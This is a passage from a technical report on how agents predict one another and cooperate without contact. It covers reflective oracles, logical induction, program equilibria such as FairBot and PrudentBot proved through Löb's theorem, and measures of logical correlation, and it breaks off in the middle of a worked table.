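Two impossibility results limit what such players can learn, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) summarizes both. John Nachbar's result, from papers of 1997 and 2005, concerns games that two players repeat forever. It assumes that no move in a single round is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does, and that a player who saw the opponent's move first could guarantee herself more than she can with any fixed move. Matching pennies meets both conditions,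 because any fixed move may lose, while a player who saw the other coin would always win.

Nachbar proved that in such games no set of strategies can have all four of these properties:

- **Learnability:** the players learn to predict each other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the set contains simple variations on its own members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- **Purity:** for every strategy in the set that randomizes, the set also contains a deterministic one that only ever makes moves to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
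- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best reply within the set.

In matching pennies, two deterministic players cannot both learn to predict each other, because each would then show the winning side of the coin, and only one player can win.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) described a case in which randomizing doesn't solve the problem. They added a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff. A rational player is willing to toss a coin only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her, and after the random change the chance of an exact tie is zero. So the players don't toss coins, and either they fail to learn to predict each other or they fail to act on what they have learned.

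Neither argument applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is better there whatever the partner does, so nobody needs to randomize. Even a player who saw her partner's move first could guarantee herself no more than the 0 she gets by always defecting. Chicken also falls outside Nachbar's result, although it has no move that is always best. A driver who swerves is sure to avoid the crash, and if she knew the other driver was going straight, swerving would still be her best move. The results apply to games like matching pennies, where nobody would trade. They matter here because the parties to an idealized trade are supposed to be able to predict any program in any situation.

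### The grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players can learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called a grain of truth. In an infinitely repeated game where everyone knows their own payoffs and sees all the moves, players who meet this condition eventually play almost as a Nash equilibrium prescribes.

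The condition is hard to meet because the other players are Bayesians too, and their strategies are best replies to their own priors. The set of strategies your prior covers therefore has to contain the best replies to beliefs about that same set. Finding a large set with this property is the grain of truth problem. The set of all strategies is too large for a prior to give each one a positive probability. A set with only one equilibrium strategy for each player works, but then the players have nothing to learn.

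*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example, based on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, of a set of strategies that contains the best replies to its own members. Every strategy in the set cooperates until some chosen round, or until the partner defects, and then defects forever. One of them has no chosen round and stops cooperating only if the partner does. Once anyone has defected, everyone expects defection from then on, so the best reply is to defect too. Before that, the best reply is to cooperate until the partner seems likely to stop soon. If you were sure that your partner would stop in round 10, you would stop in round 9.

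Two such players end up either cooperating forever or, from some round on, defecting forever. Both outcomes are consistent with accurate forecasts, and which one occurs depends on the priors. Adding "tit for tat", which copies the partner's last move, can also break the example, because the best reply may no longer be in the set.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way to give programs consistent forecasts of one another in general. Their device is a reflective oracle, an idealized component that answers questions about machines which may themselves consult it. The machines can also toss coins. A question consists of a machine M and a probability *p*, and asks whether M is more than *p* likely to output 1. If 1 stands for cooperating, the oracle must follow three rules:

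- If M cooperates with probability greater than *p*, it answers yes.
- If M cooperates with probability less than *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may give either answer, at random and with any odds.

Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine itself is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate, then defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, the machine cooperates with probability 1 − *x*.

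1. If 1 − *x* were more than 1/2, the oracle would have to say yes every time. Then *x* = 1, and the machine would never cooperate, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − *x* were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to say no every time. Then *x* = 0, and the machine would always cooperate, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − *x* = 1/2. The oracle answers at random with equal odds, and the machine cooperates half the time.

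The same argument works for other thresholds. A machine that defects when the oracle gives it a more than 80 per cent chance of cooperating, and cooperates otherwise, must cooperate exactly 80 per cent of the time.

Such an oracle has to answer every question about every machine without contradicting itself. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that one exists. Any complete set of answers, some of which may be random, determines how every machine behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers the rules allow. The theorem guarantees that at least one set of answers produces behaviour under which the rules allow those same answers.

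There is often more than one reflective oracle. Two agents that each run the other and copy its move never finish. If each instead asks the oracle whether the other is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate, and cooperates if the answer is yes, both finish after one question. The oracle may answer yes about both agents, so that both cooperate. It may also answer no about both, or answer at random with equal odds about both. All three possibilities are consistent, and each belongs to some reflective oracle. To predict the outcome, an agent would have to know which oracle it was using.

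The oracle does not supply a reason to cooperate either. Fallenstein and colleagues use it to build agents that follow causal decision theory. Payoffs are first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which turns the dilemma's −1, 0, 2 and 3 into 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. The agent then writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (1 + value of cooperating − value of defecting),

and cooperates if the oracle says that this probability is above 1/2. It never runs E, so there is no endless loop even though E refers to the partner, whose program refers back to the agent. In the dilemma, defecting is worth 0.25 more whatever the partner does, so E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle says no, and the agent defects.

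Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, so two such agents can forecast each other perfectly and still both get 0. To get cooperation, one has to change how the agents choose. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) does this with agents that predict themselves as well as others.

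### A large set with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build a set of strategies that contains every strategy an ordinary program can compute, as well as the best replies to beliefs about the set. The construction goes roughly like this:

1. List every program that can toss coins and consult one fixed reflective oracle.
2. Some of these programs may never answer. The oracle gives each of them a complete set of probabilities anyway. A player can find these by asking whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time.
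3. Choose a prior that gives every program on the list a positive probability, for example by giving shorter programs more weight.
4. Average the programs' forecasts using those weights. A program with the oracle can compute this average, so the average is itself on the list.
5. Compute the best reply to the average. An ordinary program can get stuck here, because if two moves are exactly equally good, ever closer estimates of their values will never show which is better. The oracle breaks the tie, possibly at random, so the best reply is also on the list.

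Each Bayesian player gives positive probability to the others, even though they are as powerful as it is. A Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than what it predicts.

Nachbar's result does not apply to the set because the set lacks purity, which Wyeth and colleagues show with a strategy that works like a diagonal program. In round *t*, it queries the oracle for what the *t*-th program on the list is likely to do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy appears somewhere on the list, so in some round it makes a move that Wyeth and colleagues' strategy is certain not to make. The set therefore has no deterministic strategy of the kind that purity requires.

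Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. Their random payoffs can be any real numbers, but the construction allows only payoffs that a program can output, which excludes most real numbers. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value. This is a legitimate reply, but a fragile one because it depends on exact ties.

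Even with a grain of truth, players who don't know the rules of their game can play badly. Leike and colleagues describe two players who repeatedly play matching pennies without knowing what game it is. One shows heads, heads, tails over and over, while the other always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds, and the second could easily do better by changing. Each sticks to its pattern because its prior gives a high probability to getting nothing forever after any deviation. Neither deviates, so neither finds out that this is false.

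To avoid this, Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling. Each player occasionally picks one of its hypotheses at random, with probabilities that match its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Players who do this explore enough to correct such errors. In any game that a program can compute, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply to the others approaches 1 as the game goes on.

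### Computable only in the limit

No program can do what a reflective oracle does, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. This means a program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has settled.

The halting problem is limit-computable in the same sense. You can start by guessing that a program will never stop, then run it and change your guess if it stops. You will change your guess at most once, and your last guess will be right, though you may never know that it is the last.

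The procedure for constructing the oracle searches through partial oracles. At stage *k*, it considers only the first *k* questions, allows only answers whose probabilities are multiples of 1/2*ᵏ*, and runs each machine for at most *k* steps. These limits let it check in finite time whether a set of answers breaks the rules. If it can't extend the answers to the next stage, it goes back and changes earlier ones. The answers at any given stage eventually stop changing.

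The oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine using it could also work out, accurately enough, how likely the oracle was to say yes about the machine itself, because the oracle is limit-computable. The machine could then do the opposite with certainty. But the oracle has to be right about any machine whose behaviour is certain, so this is a contradiction. Answering at random in borderline cases hides just enough information to prevent this contradiction.

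If a machine might never answer, the oracle may assign the missing probability in any way. For example, the two-instruction agent used to prove Rice's theorem runs a program M and then cooperates. If M never stops, the agent never does anything, but the oracle may still predict that it is certain to cooperate. A trader who cooperated because of that forecast would get nothing in return.

### Whose oracle?

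Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 authors, extended the result in 2025. The earlier paper concentrated on games with unknown rules and, they say, did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They prove that ordinary Bayesian players in a known, infinitely repeated game will come to play very nearly as a Nash equilibrium prescribes. Leike and colleagues had thought that each player would need to know that the others were Bayesian, but the proof does not require this. The newer construction also handles games with more than two moves and players with different sets of moves, and it produces agents with consistent beliefs about their own future choices.

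The weak point is that all the players must consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might apply to members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

The two agents that ask about each other can fail to cooperate if they use different oracles. Suppose A's oracle answers yes about both agents, while B's answers no about both. A cooperates, B defects, and A gets −1. A's oracle is consistent, but it describes a B that shares A's oracle, and the real B doesn't. Parties in separate universes could end up with the same oracle if they happened to run the same search and list the questions in the same order. But they can't agree on this in advance, so each would have to guess the other's choice, which is the kind of problem the oracle was supposed to solve.

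### Putting a price on unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a different method that needs no oracle. It is an ordinary program that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises the probabilities every day. These statements include claims about what a given program will output. Standard probability theory can't handle uncertainty about such statements. A true mathematical statement follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the theory requires you to be at least as sure of it as you are that 1 + 1 = 2.

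"Logical Induction" treats the probability of a statement as its price in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 1/2. Speculators buy and sell at these prices. The central requirement is that no speculator whose strategy can be computed reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

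Many useful properties follow from this requirement. For example, the price of a statement that nobody can disprove can't fall to zero in the long run. A speculator could spend 50 cents on a share when the price dropped below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on, never risking more than $1. If the price kept falling towards zero, she would collect an unlimited number of shares, each of which might still pay $1. The requirement rules this out, so the price has to stay above some positive level.

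The method also learns patterns. If nobody has a fast way to calculate distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*-th digit is a 7" will approach 10 cents as *n* grows. The method also learns patterns in the halting problem. If a fast procedure lists programs that all stop, it learns to give "the *n*-th program stops" a probability close to 1 by day *n*, even if running that program would take far longer. It learns to give a probability close to 0 if the programs provably never stop.

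A trader could use this method to forecast partners of a familiar type. If every program on a list finishes some calculation and then cooperates, the method will learn to expect cooperation without running the programs. This is consistent with Turing's theorem because the guarantee covers only patterns in the long run, not every program on every day.

### A sentence about its own price

The market's version of the contrary agent is a sentence from Garrabrant and colleagues that is true exactly when its own price is below 80 cents on day *n*. If the price that day is 70 cents, the sentence is true, and a buyer makes 30 cents on each share. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and a seller makes 90 cents on each share. So speculators buy whenever the price is noticeably below 80 cents and sell whenever it is noticeably above.

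"Logical Induction" considers sentences equivalent to the claim that their own price on day *n* is below 80 cents. It proves that, as *n* grows, the day-*n* price of these sentences approaches 80 cents, so closely that no speculator can reliably tell in time which side it will land on. Over many days, the sentences look true about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a friend with a brain scanner asks how confident you are in the claim "At ten o'clock tomorrow, your confidence in this claim will be below 80 per cent." If you become very confident, the claim looks false, and if you lose confidence, it looks true.

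The same reasoning applies to a partner that calculates the market's price for "this partner will cooperate on day *n*" and cooperates only if the price is below 50 cents. The price approaches 50 cents, which matches the answer a reflective oracle gives about a contrary machine. Unlike the oracle's answer, which is truly random, the price is a definite number, so someone with enough computing power could calculate it exactly and see what the partner will do, just as a more powerful predictor could follow Scriven's agent through her whole calculation.

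The drawbacks are serious, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit most of them. The program uses its resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or after a length of time for which they have only poor bounds. They call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. It also does not make decisions. They prove that the method still meets the requirement if you change its prices in any way on finitely many days. In their example, someone could completely ruin its beliefs on day 23. The guarantees would not protect an acausal trader who had to decide that day.

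### What these forecasts are worth to a trader

Reflective oracles and logical induction remove one possible argument for the strong reading, that mutual prediction is incoherent because agents who predict each other must contradict themselves. When predictions are probabilities, an agent that does the opposite of what is predicted gets an intermediate probability, and all the agents' beliefs are consistent.

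But consistent beliefs about a contrary agent are useless for trade. A forecast that is right only half the time gives *d* = 0, so cooperation isn't worthwhile however large the benefit. A higher probability of cooperation doesn't help if it doesn't depend on what you do. Suppose a partner defects when an oracle assigns it more than an 80 per cent chance of cooperating, and cooperates otherwise. It cooperates 80 per cent of the time, whatever you do, so your expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 if you cooperate and 2.4 if you defect.

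A forecast of 1/2 doesn't prevent trade if your partner is an exact copy of you, because *d* is then 1 however unsure you are of what you will both do. To trade, you need a forecast of your partner's choice that depends on which choice you imagine making.

Randomizing can destroy the dependence between identical machines' moves. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the oracle's random answers are independent, even when two machines ask the same question. Two identical contrary machines would therefore make the same move only half the time, and one that learned its own move would learn nothing about the other's.

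Learning doesn't help traders who meet only once and never see each other's moves. In the theorems about Bayesian players, beliefs become accurate after enough rounds, but a trader in another universe has no rounds to learn from. The prior's grain of truth may also be tiny. A prior that gives your partner's actual strategy a probability of one in a billion satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's condition, and over enough rounds you would learn to predict your partner. But for a single decision, nearly all the probability is still on other strategies, and whether to cooperate depends on what those strategies would do.

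## Reaching agreement through shared or readable code instead of simulation

Two traders can forecast each other consistently and still both defect, because trade requires each trader's forecast of the other to change with its own choice. Programs that read each other's code can make such forecasts with certainty, without running each other. Traders in separate universes have no code to read, so these results help them only if something else can replace the code.

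### Submitting programs instead of moves

Suppose you and your partner each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for you. Each program receives the other's source code as input, then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same.

Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, but there are equilibria that are better for both players. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, among others, with a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If you both submit it, you both get 2. If only your partner submits it, their program defects and you get at most 0, so neither of you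 gains by switching.

A copy-matching program compares the other program's text with its own, so it doesn't have to predict anything. The comparison takes about as many steps as the texts have characters, so it always ends. If the texts match, each program's comparison establishes that *d* is 1.

The weakness is that the texts have to match exactly. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes both defect. A Python version and a C++ version would also defect against each other, although they follow the same rule. You could give your program a list of other texts to accept, but you would have to work out beforehand which programs belong on it, and each of those would have to accept the text of yours, including its list.

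### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot. It looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, in which statements about programs can be encoded as statements about numbers.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof of what that program does. If its axioms are sound, FairBot cannot prove that a defecting program cooperates, so it defects against every program that defects against it and never gets −1.

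Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This is harder to see because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other committing first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and every one either answered wrongly at first or gave an invalid argument for the right answer. Most expected both proof searches to fail.

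The proof relies on Löb's theorem, which states that a system of axioms that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

This is surprising because "if S is provable, then S is true" sounds harmless for any S. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable in arithmetic, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, and so would prove something false if the hypothesis were false. In general, arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only if it can prove S.

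Now let S be "both FairBots cooperate":

1. If S has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each FairBot then cooperates, so S is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from the programs' code, so arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove S. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Mutual defection would require both programs to find no proof, but by step 4 there is a proof to find. The outcome depends on what each program searches for. For example, a program might cooperate unless it finds a proof that its partner defects. By the same reasoning, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

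### A search with a limit

FairBot in this form searches forever if no proof exists. Critch therefore considers a FairBot that looks only for proofs of at most *k* characters. Only finitely many texts are that short, so the search always ends. But the proof that two FairBots cooperate now has to fit within the limit, and Löb's original theorem doesn't limit the length of proofs.

Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that a FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with a copy of itself. It follows from the code that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. To get from there to *p*(*k*) itself, Critch uses a helper statement H(*k*) that refers to itself:

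> If H(*k*) has a proof of at most √*k* characters, then *p*(*k*) is true.

(Critch allows other limits in place of √*k*, provided that they grow much more slowly than *k* and much faster than the number of digits in *k*.) The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose H(*k*) has a proof of at most √*k* characters.
2. The axioms are strong enough to check that proof, so there is also a proof, not too much longer, that H(*k*) has a proof of at most √*k* characters.
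3. H(*k*) says that *p*(*k*) is true in that case. Combining the proof of H(*k*) with the proof from step 2 therefore gives a proof of *p*(*k*).
4. The combined proof grows more slowly than *k*, so it fits within the limit once *k* is large enough. Both FairBots then find a proof and cooperate, so *p*(*k*) is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if H(*k*) has a proof of at most √*k* characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. This is exactly what H(*k*) says, so they prove H(*k*) for every large enough *k*.
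6. The proof in step 5 covers all large values of *k* at once, so its length is fixed. Applying it to one particular *k* only requires writing that number down. For large *k*, the whole proof is shorter than √*k* characters, so the supposition in step 1 is true.
7. By steps 2 to 4, a proof of *p*(*k*) fits within the limit, and both FairBots cooperate.

Step 5 establishes the supposition that the earlier steps depend on. The reasoning from that supposition to *p*(*k*) is itself a proof of H(*k*), and this proof is short enough to make the supposition true. The argument describes what a FairBot would do if a proof existed, which doesn't require running a FairBot, and it refers to the search limit only by its digits. Two FairBots therefore avoid the endless regress of mutual simulation.

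The limit *k* must be large because the proof has to contain the fixed argument and a description of the programs. If *k* is too small, both searches fail and both FairBots defect. Raising *k* helps because the limit grows much faster than the proof. Raising it from a million characters to a billion adds only three digits to the number that the proof must include. Critch's theorem shows that a sufficient threshold exists but does not calculate it.

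Nobody could run this search as described, because even a two-symbol alphabet allows more than 10^300 texts of up to 1,000 characters. A practical version would have to try promising arguments first, such as the one above.

### Cooperation between different programs

Critch extends the result to programs with different texts. He calls an agent fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its partner cooperates, with a search limit that allows for the length of the partner's code. For any two fair agents there is a threshold, and they cooperate if both their search limits are above it.

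Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate without using the same axioms. One could use arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, and the other arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. They would still cooperate because any proof in plain arithmetic is also a proof in both systems. FairBots therefore need only some mathematics in common, while players with reflective oracles must all consult the same oracle.

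A program can also avoid the simulation regress by cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise running its partner and copying the partner's move. Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that such a program cooperates with FairBot. Programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves cooperate with neither this program nor FairBot.

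FairBot checks whether its partner will cooperate, but not whether the partner's cooperation depends on its own. Against a program that always cooperates, *d* is zero, and FairBot gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, and it defects against unconditional cooperators.

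When PrudentBot meets FairBot, its additional test requires a proof that FairBot's search fails against a defector. PrudentBot cannot prove this from arithmetic alone, just as the predictor could not prove that Marion would take one box, so for this test PrudentBot adds the axiom that arithmetic is consistent.

### Refusing what it cannot verify

FairBot does not contradict Rice's theorem, because it defects against any program whose cooperation it cannot verify, including some that would have cooperated.

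Suppose a diagonal program gives its own source code to a FairBot with a limited proof search, then does the opposite of what FairBot does. If FairBot found a proof that the diagonal program cooperates, FairBot would cooperate and the diagonal program would defect, making the proof wrong. So no such proof exists, and FairBot defects while the diagonal program cooperates. FairBot gets 3 and the diagonal program gets −1, so defying the prediction hurts only the diagonal program.

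A more important example is a case that Critch and two co-authors had left open, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves for one particular proof system. In this case, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), the paper's name for the FairBot with a limit, plays against CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which sounds generous but defects against its own copy.

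The solution uses the symmetry between the two programs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues set up their axioms so that the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore either both succeed or both fail, so the programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit.

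CupodBot cooperates unless it finds proof that its partner will defect. It cooperates with DupocBot, but DupocBot cannot prove this and defects, so CupodBot gets −1 and DupocBot gets 3.

Other cases remain open, such as a program that defects only if it can prove that its partner is CupodBot. This program cooperates with DupocBot, but only because its search for such a proof finds nothing. To confirm that it will cooperate, DupocBot needs a proof, within its own limit, that a search with the same limit fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof of failure can sometimes need more characters than the search allowed. Whether this proof fits within DupocBot's limit is tied to an unsolved question about how long a system's proofs of its own consistency must be, so they work out the consequences under both answers.

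They also found an error in an earlier claim by Critch and his co-authors about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner will defect". Critch and his co-authors had stated that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates, but it defects against everyone once its limit is large enough. A proof that it will defect would also prove the "if" statement, because the statement's first half would be false. The program would then find that proof and defect. So if "it defects" is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem makes it provable. Self-fulfilling proofs can therefore lead to defection as easily as to cooperation.

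### Checking the results by machine

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues formalized theirs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They designed the definitions, and language models wrote most of the code. Because Lean checks the proofs, it doesn't matter who wrote them, but readers still have to trust that the definitions describe the intended programs. There are ten such definitions, not counting those in an existing library of logic.

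Most of the code concerns step 2 of Critch's argument, which requires that any statement with a short proof also has a reasonably short proof that the first proof exists. Critch thought the second proof's length should be roughly proportional to the first's in a well-designed system. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much looser bound, a polynomial of degree 16. The argument still works with a much smaller limit in place of √*k*.

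### Programs with partial information

Duclaux and colleagues tested what happens when programs have partial information about their partner, rather than full access to its code or no information at all. They used the same payoffs as the dilemma in this report and chose eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Instead of its partner's code, each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. Programs close to the actual partner got higher probabilities.

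They measured closeness in two ways. The behavioural measure counts the opponents against which two programs make different moves. The syntactic measure is the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger one.

They then varied two quantities:

- **Transparency** is the share of the uncertainty about the partner's identity that the information removes on average. At 0 a program learns nothing, and at 1 it knows exactly which program it faces. Eight equally likely programs make three bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.5 removes a bit and a half.
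- **Caution** is the probability a program requires before it cooperates. With caution 0.8, it cooperates if there is at least an 80 per cent probability that its partner is one it would cooperate with if it knew the partner's identity.

For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations from 1,000 random starting mixtures. Programs that earned more than the average became more common. This table shows the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, in steps of 0.01:

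| Caution | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shift to full cooperation is abrupt. With caution 0.8 and the behavioural measure, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection, while at 0.48 every simulated population ends up cooperating fully. Below the thresholds, populations almost always end up defecting, except in three narrow ranges of transparency under the behavioural measure, where they cycle without settling and reach mutual cooperation only about a fifth of the time.

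So programs can cooperate without identifying their partner exactly, as long as they don't require certainty. But they lose FairBot's protection against exploitation, because the actual partner may be a defector that resembles a cooperator.

The exact thresholds are tentative because they depend on eight hand-picked programs and on one answer to the unsolved question about proof lengths. Under the other answer, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but each level of caution no longer has a single threshold. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

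### Traders who cannot read each other's code

Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their moves at the same time. They cooperate even though neither printout can affect the other, so their agreement does not require any contact at the time of choosing. FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no program can get the higher payoff that a causal decision theorist might tell one of them to collect by printing "defect".

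This method requires earlier contact, because each computer must already have the other program's code. Traders in separate universes have no way to obtain it. Even a trader that guessed the code correctly could not confirm that its partner was running it.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to rule out agreement between such traders. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that makes a different move but looks the same to the other player. Then pure program equilibria, in which neither player picks a program at random, can only produce the outcomes of the ordinary game's pure equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. A partner who can only test your program on sample inputs can't rule out such a replacement if you can recognize the tests and behave differently afterwards. A partner who receives no information from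 your universe can't distinguish your program from any other.

But the theorem assumes that, in an equilibrium, each player considers changing its own program while the other's stays the same. Causal decision theorists reason this way, and anyone who accepts the reasons premise may reject this reasoning. If your partner is an exact copy that chooses its program the same way you do, you can't switch programs while it keeps the old one. The theorem therefore shows that programs designed to read code give separated traders no new reason to cooperate if they reason causally, but it doesn't show that *d* is zero between them. Any dependence has to come from elsewhere, such as a shared decision procedure.

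*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) illustrates numerically how much dependence is needed for cooperation. Its players choose numbers instead of programs. A player's probability of cooperating rises with its own number and, γ times as strongly, with its partner's. Each player repeatedly adjusts its number to increase its own payoff. Starting near even odds, they move towards cooperation only if γ is above a threshold. For the payoffs of the dilemma, this threshold works out to 1/3, which is also the value of *d* above which cooperating is the better choice.

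Todorov and colleagues write γ into the rules and assume each player has full access to the other's number. When they instead let neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other, starting from no response, the networks did not reliably reach cooperation. This suggests that self-interested learning may not create the dependence if none exists at the start.

Separated traders have three possible substitutes for their partner's code. One is their own code. If you have reason to think your partner is a near-copy of you, you can study your own program and infer that what you find is probably true of your partner's too. The copy need not be exact, because FairBots can cooperate even when they differ in wording, language and axioms. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would be useless here, because you have no text to compare and could not agree beforehand on which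 version to use.

Another substitute is a description of a type of partner, such as "fair agents". Knowing that your partner is fair isn't enough, though. Critch's theorem covers every pair of fair agents, but how high their search limits must be depends on the pair, so you can't tell whether yours are high enough without knowing your partner's program. A fair agent also needs its partner's code to know what to prove, so it would need a different rule to deal with a whole type.

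The remaining substitute is to guess the partner's code or behaviour. Even reading the code is unreliable without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code.

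If a partner could read you that accurately whether you cooperate or defect, *d* would be about 0.76 at the higher figure, more than enough for the dilemma. But the test is easier than a trade, because the opponent's behaviour is fixed and no strategy reads its opponent's code. The models also had the real code, while a separated trader would have to guess the code as well as interpret it.

With any of these substitutes, a proof guarantees only how the program in the proof behaves. If you prove that a program M would cooperate with you, and you are 70 per cent sure that your partner is running M, you can be at least 70 per cent sure that your partner will cooperate. That isn't enough to justify cooperating yourself, because M may be responding to a guess about your code that won't change if you defect.

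But if M is your own program, running for the same reasons as yours, *d* is 1, provided you accept the reasons premise. Cooperating then has a higher expected payoff than defecting as long as you think there is more than a one-in-three chance that your partner is such a program, assuming that other partners don't respond to your choice at all. You could still get −1, which can never happen to FairBot when it has the real code.

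## Estimating how strongly two decision procedures are correlated

An exact copy of you that decides by fixed rules in the same situation cannot defect while you cooperate, so *d* is 1 and nobody has to estimate it. Most partners would be only somewhat like you, so trading with them depends on someone estimating *d* in limited time.

Comparing the texts of two programs is a poor way to estimate *d*. Renaming every variable changes much of a program's text but none of its behaviour, while swapping "more than" for "less than" in one line may reverse every decision. Past decisions can also mislead, since a program that always cooperates has a *d* of zero but may have matched all your decisions so far.

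In *Logical Correlation* (2025), the blogger niplav notes that there is no established way to estimate logical correlation and argues that a measure should take into account how two programs reach their answers. A twin of yours with a slightly longer fingernail is strictly a different program, but you would still cooperate with it because nearly all its internal states match yours. Another program might give the same answers as you for entirely different reasons, and then a small change in the input could make your answers differ.

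### Comparing the steps of two programs

niplav's formula treats a running program as a series of snapshots of its memory, one after each step. The last snapshot is the output. For two programs that both halt,

score = Δ(outputs) + 1 − *e*^(−*S*)

Δ measures how different two strings of 0s and 1s are, for instance by counting the positions where they differ. To get *S*, you line up the two series of snapshots at their ends, multiply the difference *k* steps before the end by γ*ᵏ*, and add up the results. Because γ is between 0 and 1, steps close to the output matter most. A low score means a high correlation, and identical series score 0.

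Suppose programs A and B each fill three cells with 1s, one cell per step. A starts from the left and B from the right.

| Steps before the end | A's memory | B's memory | Cells that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 001 | 2 |
| 1 | 110 | 011 | 2 |
| 0 | 111 | 111 | 0 |

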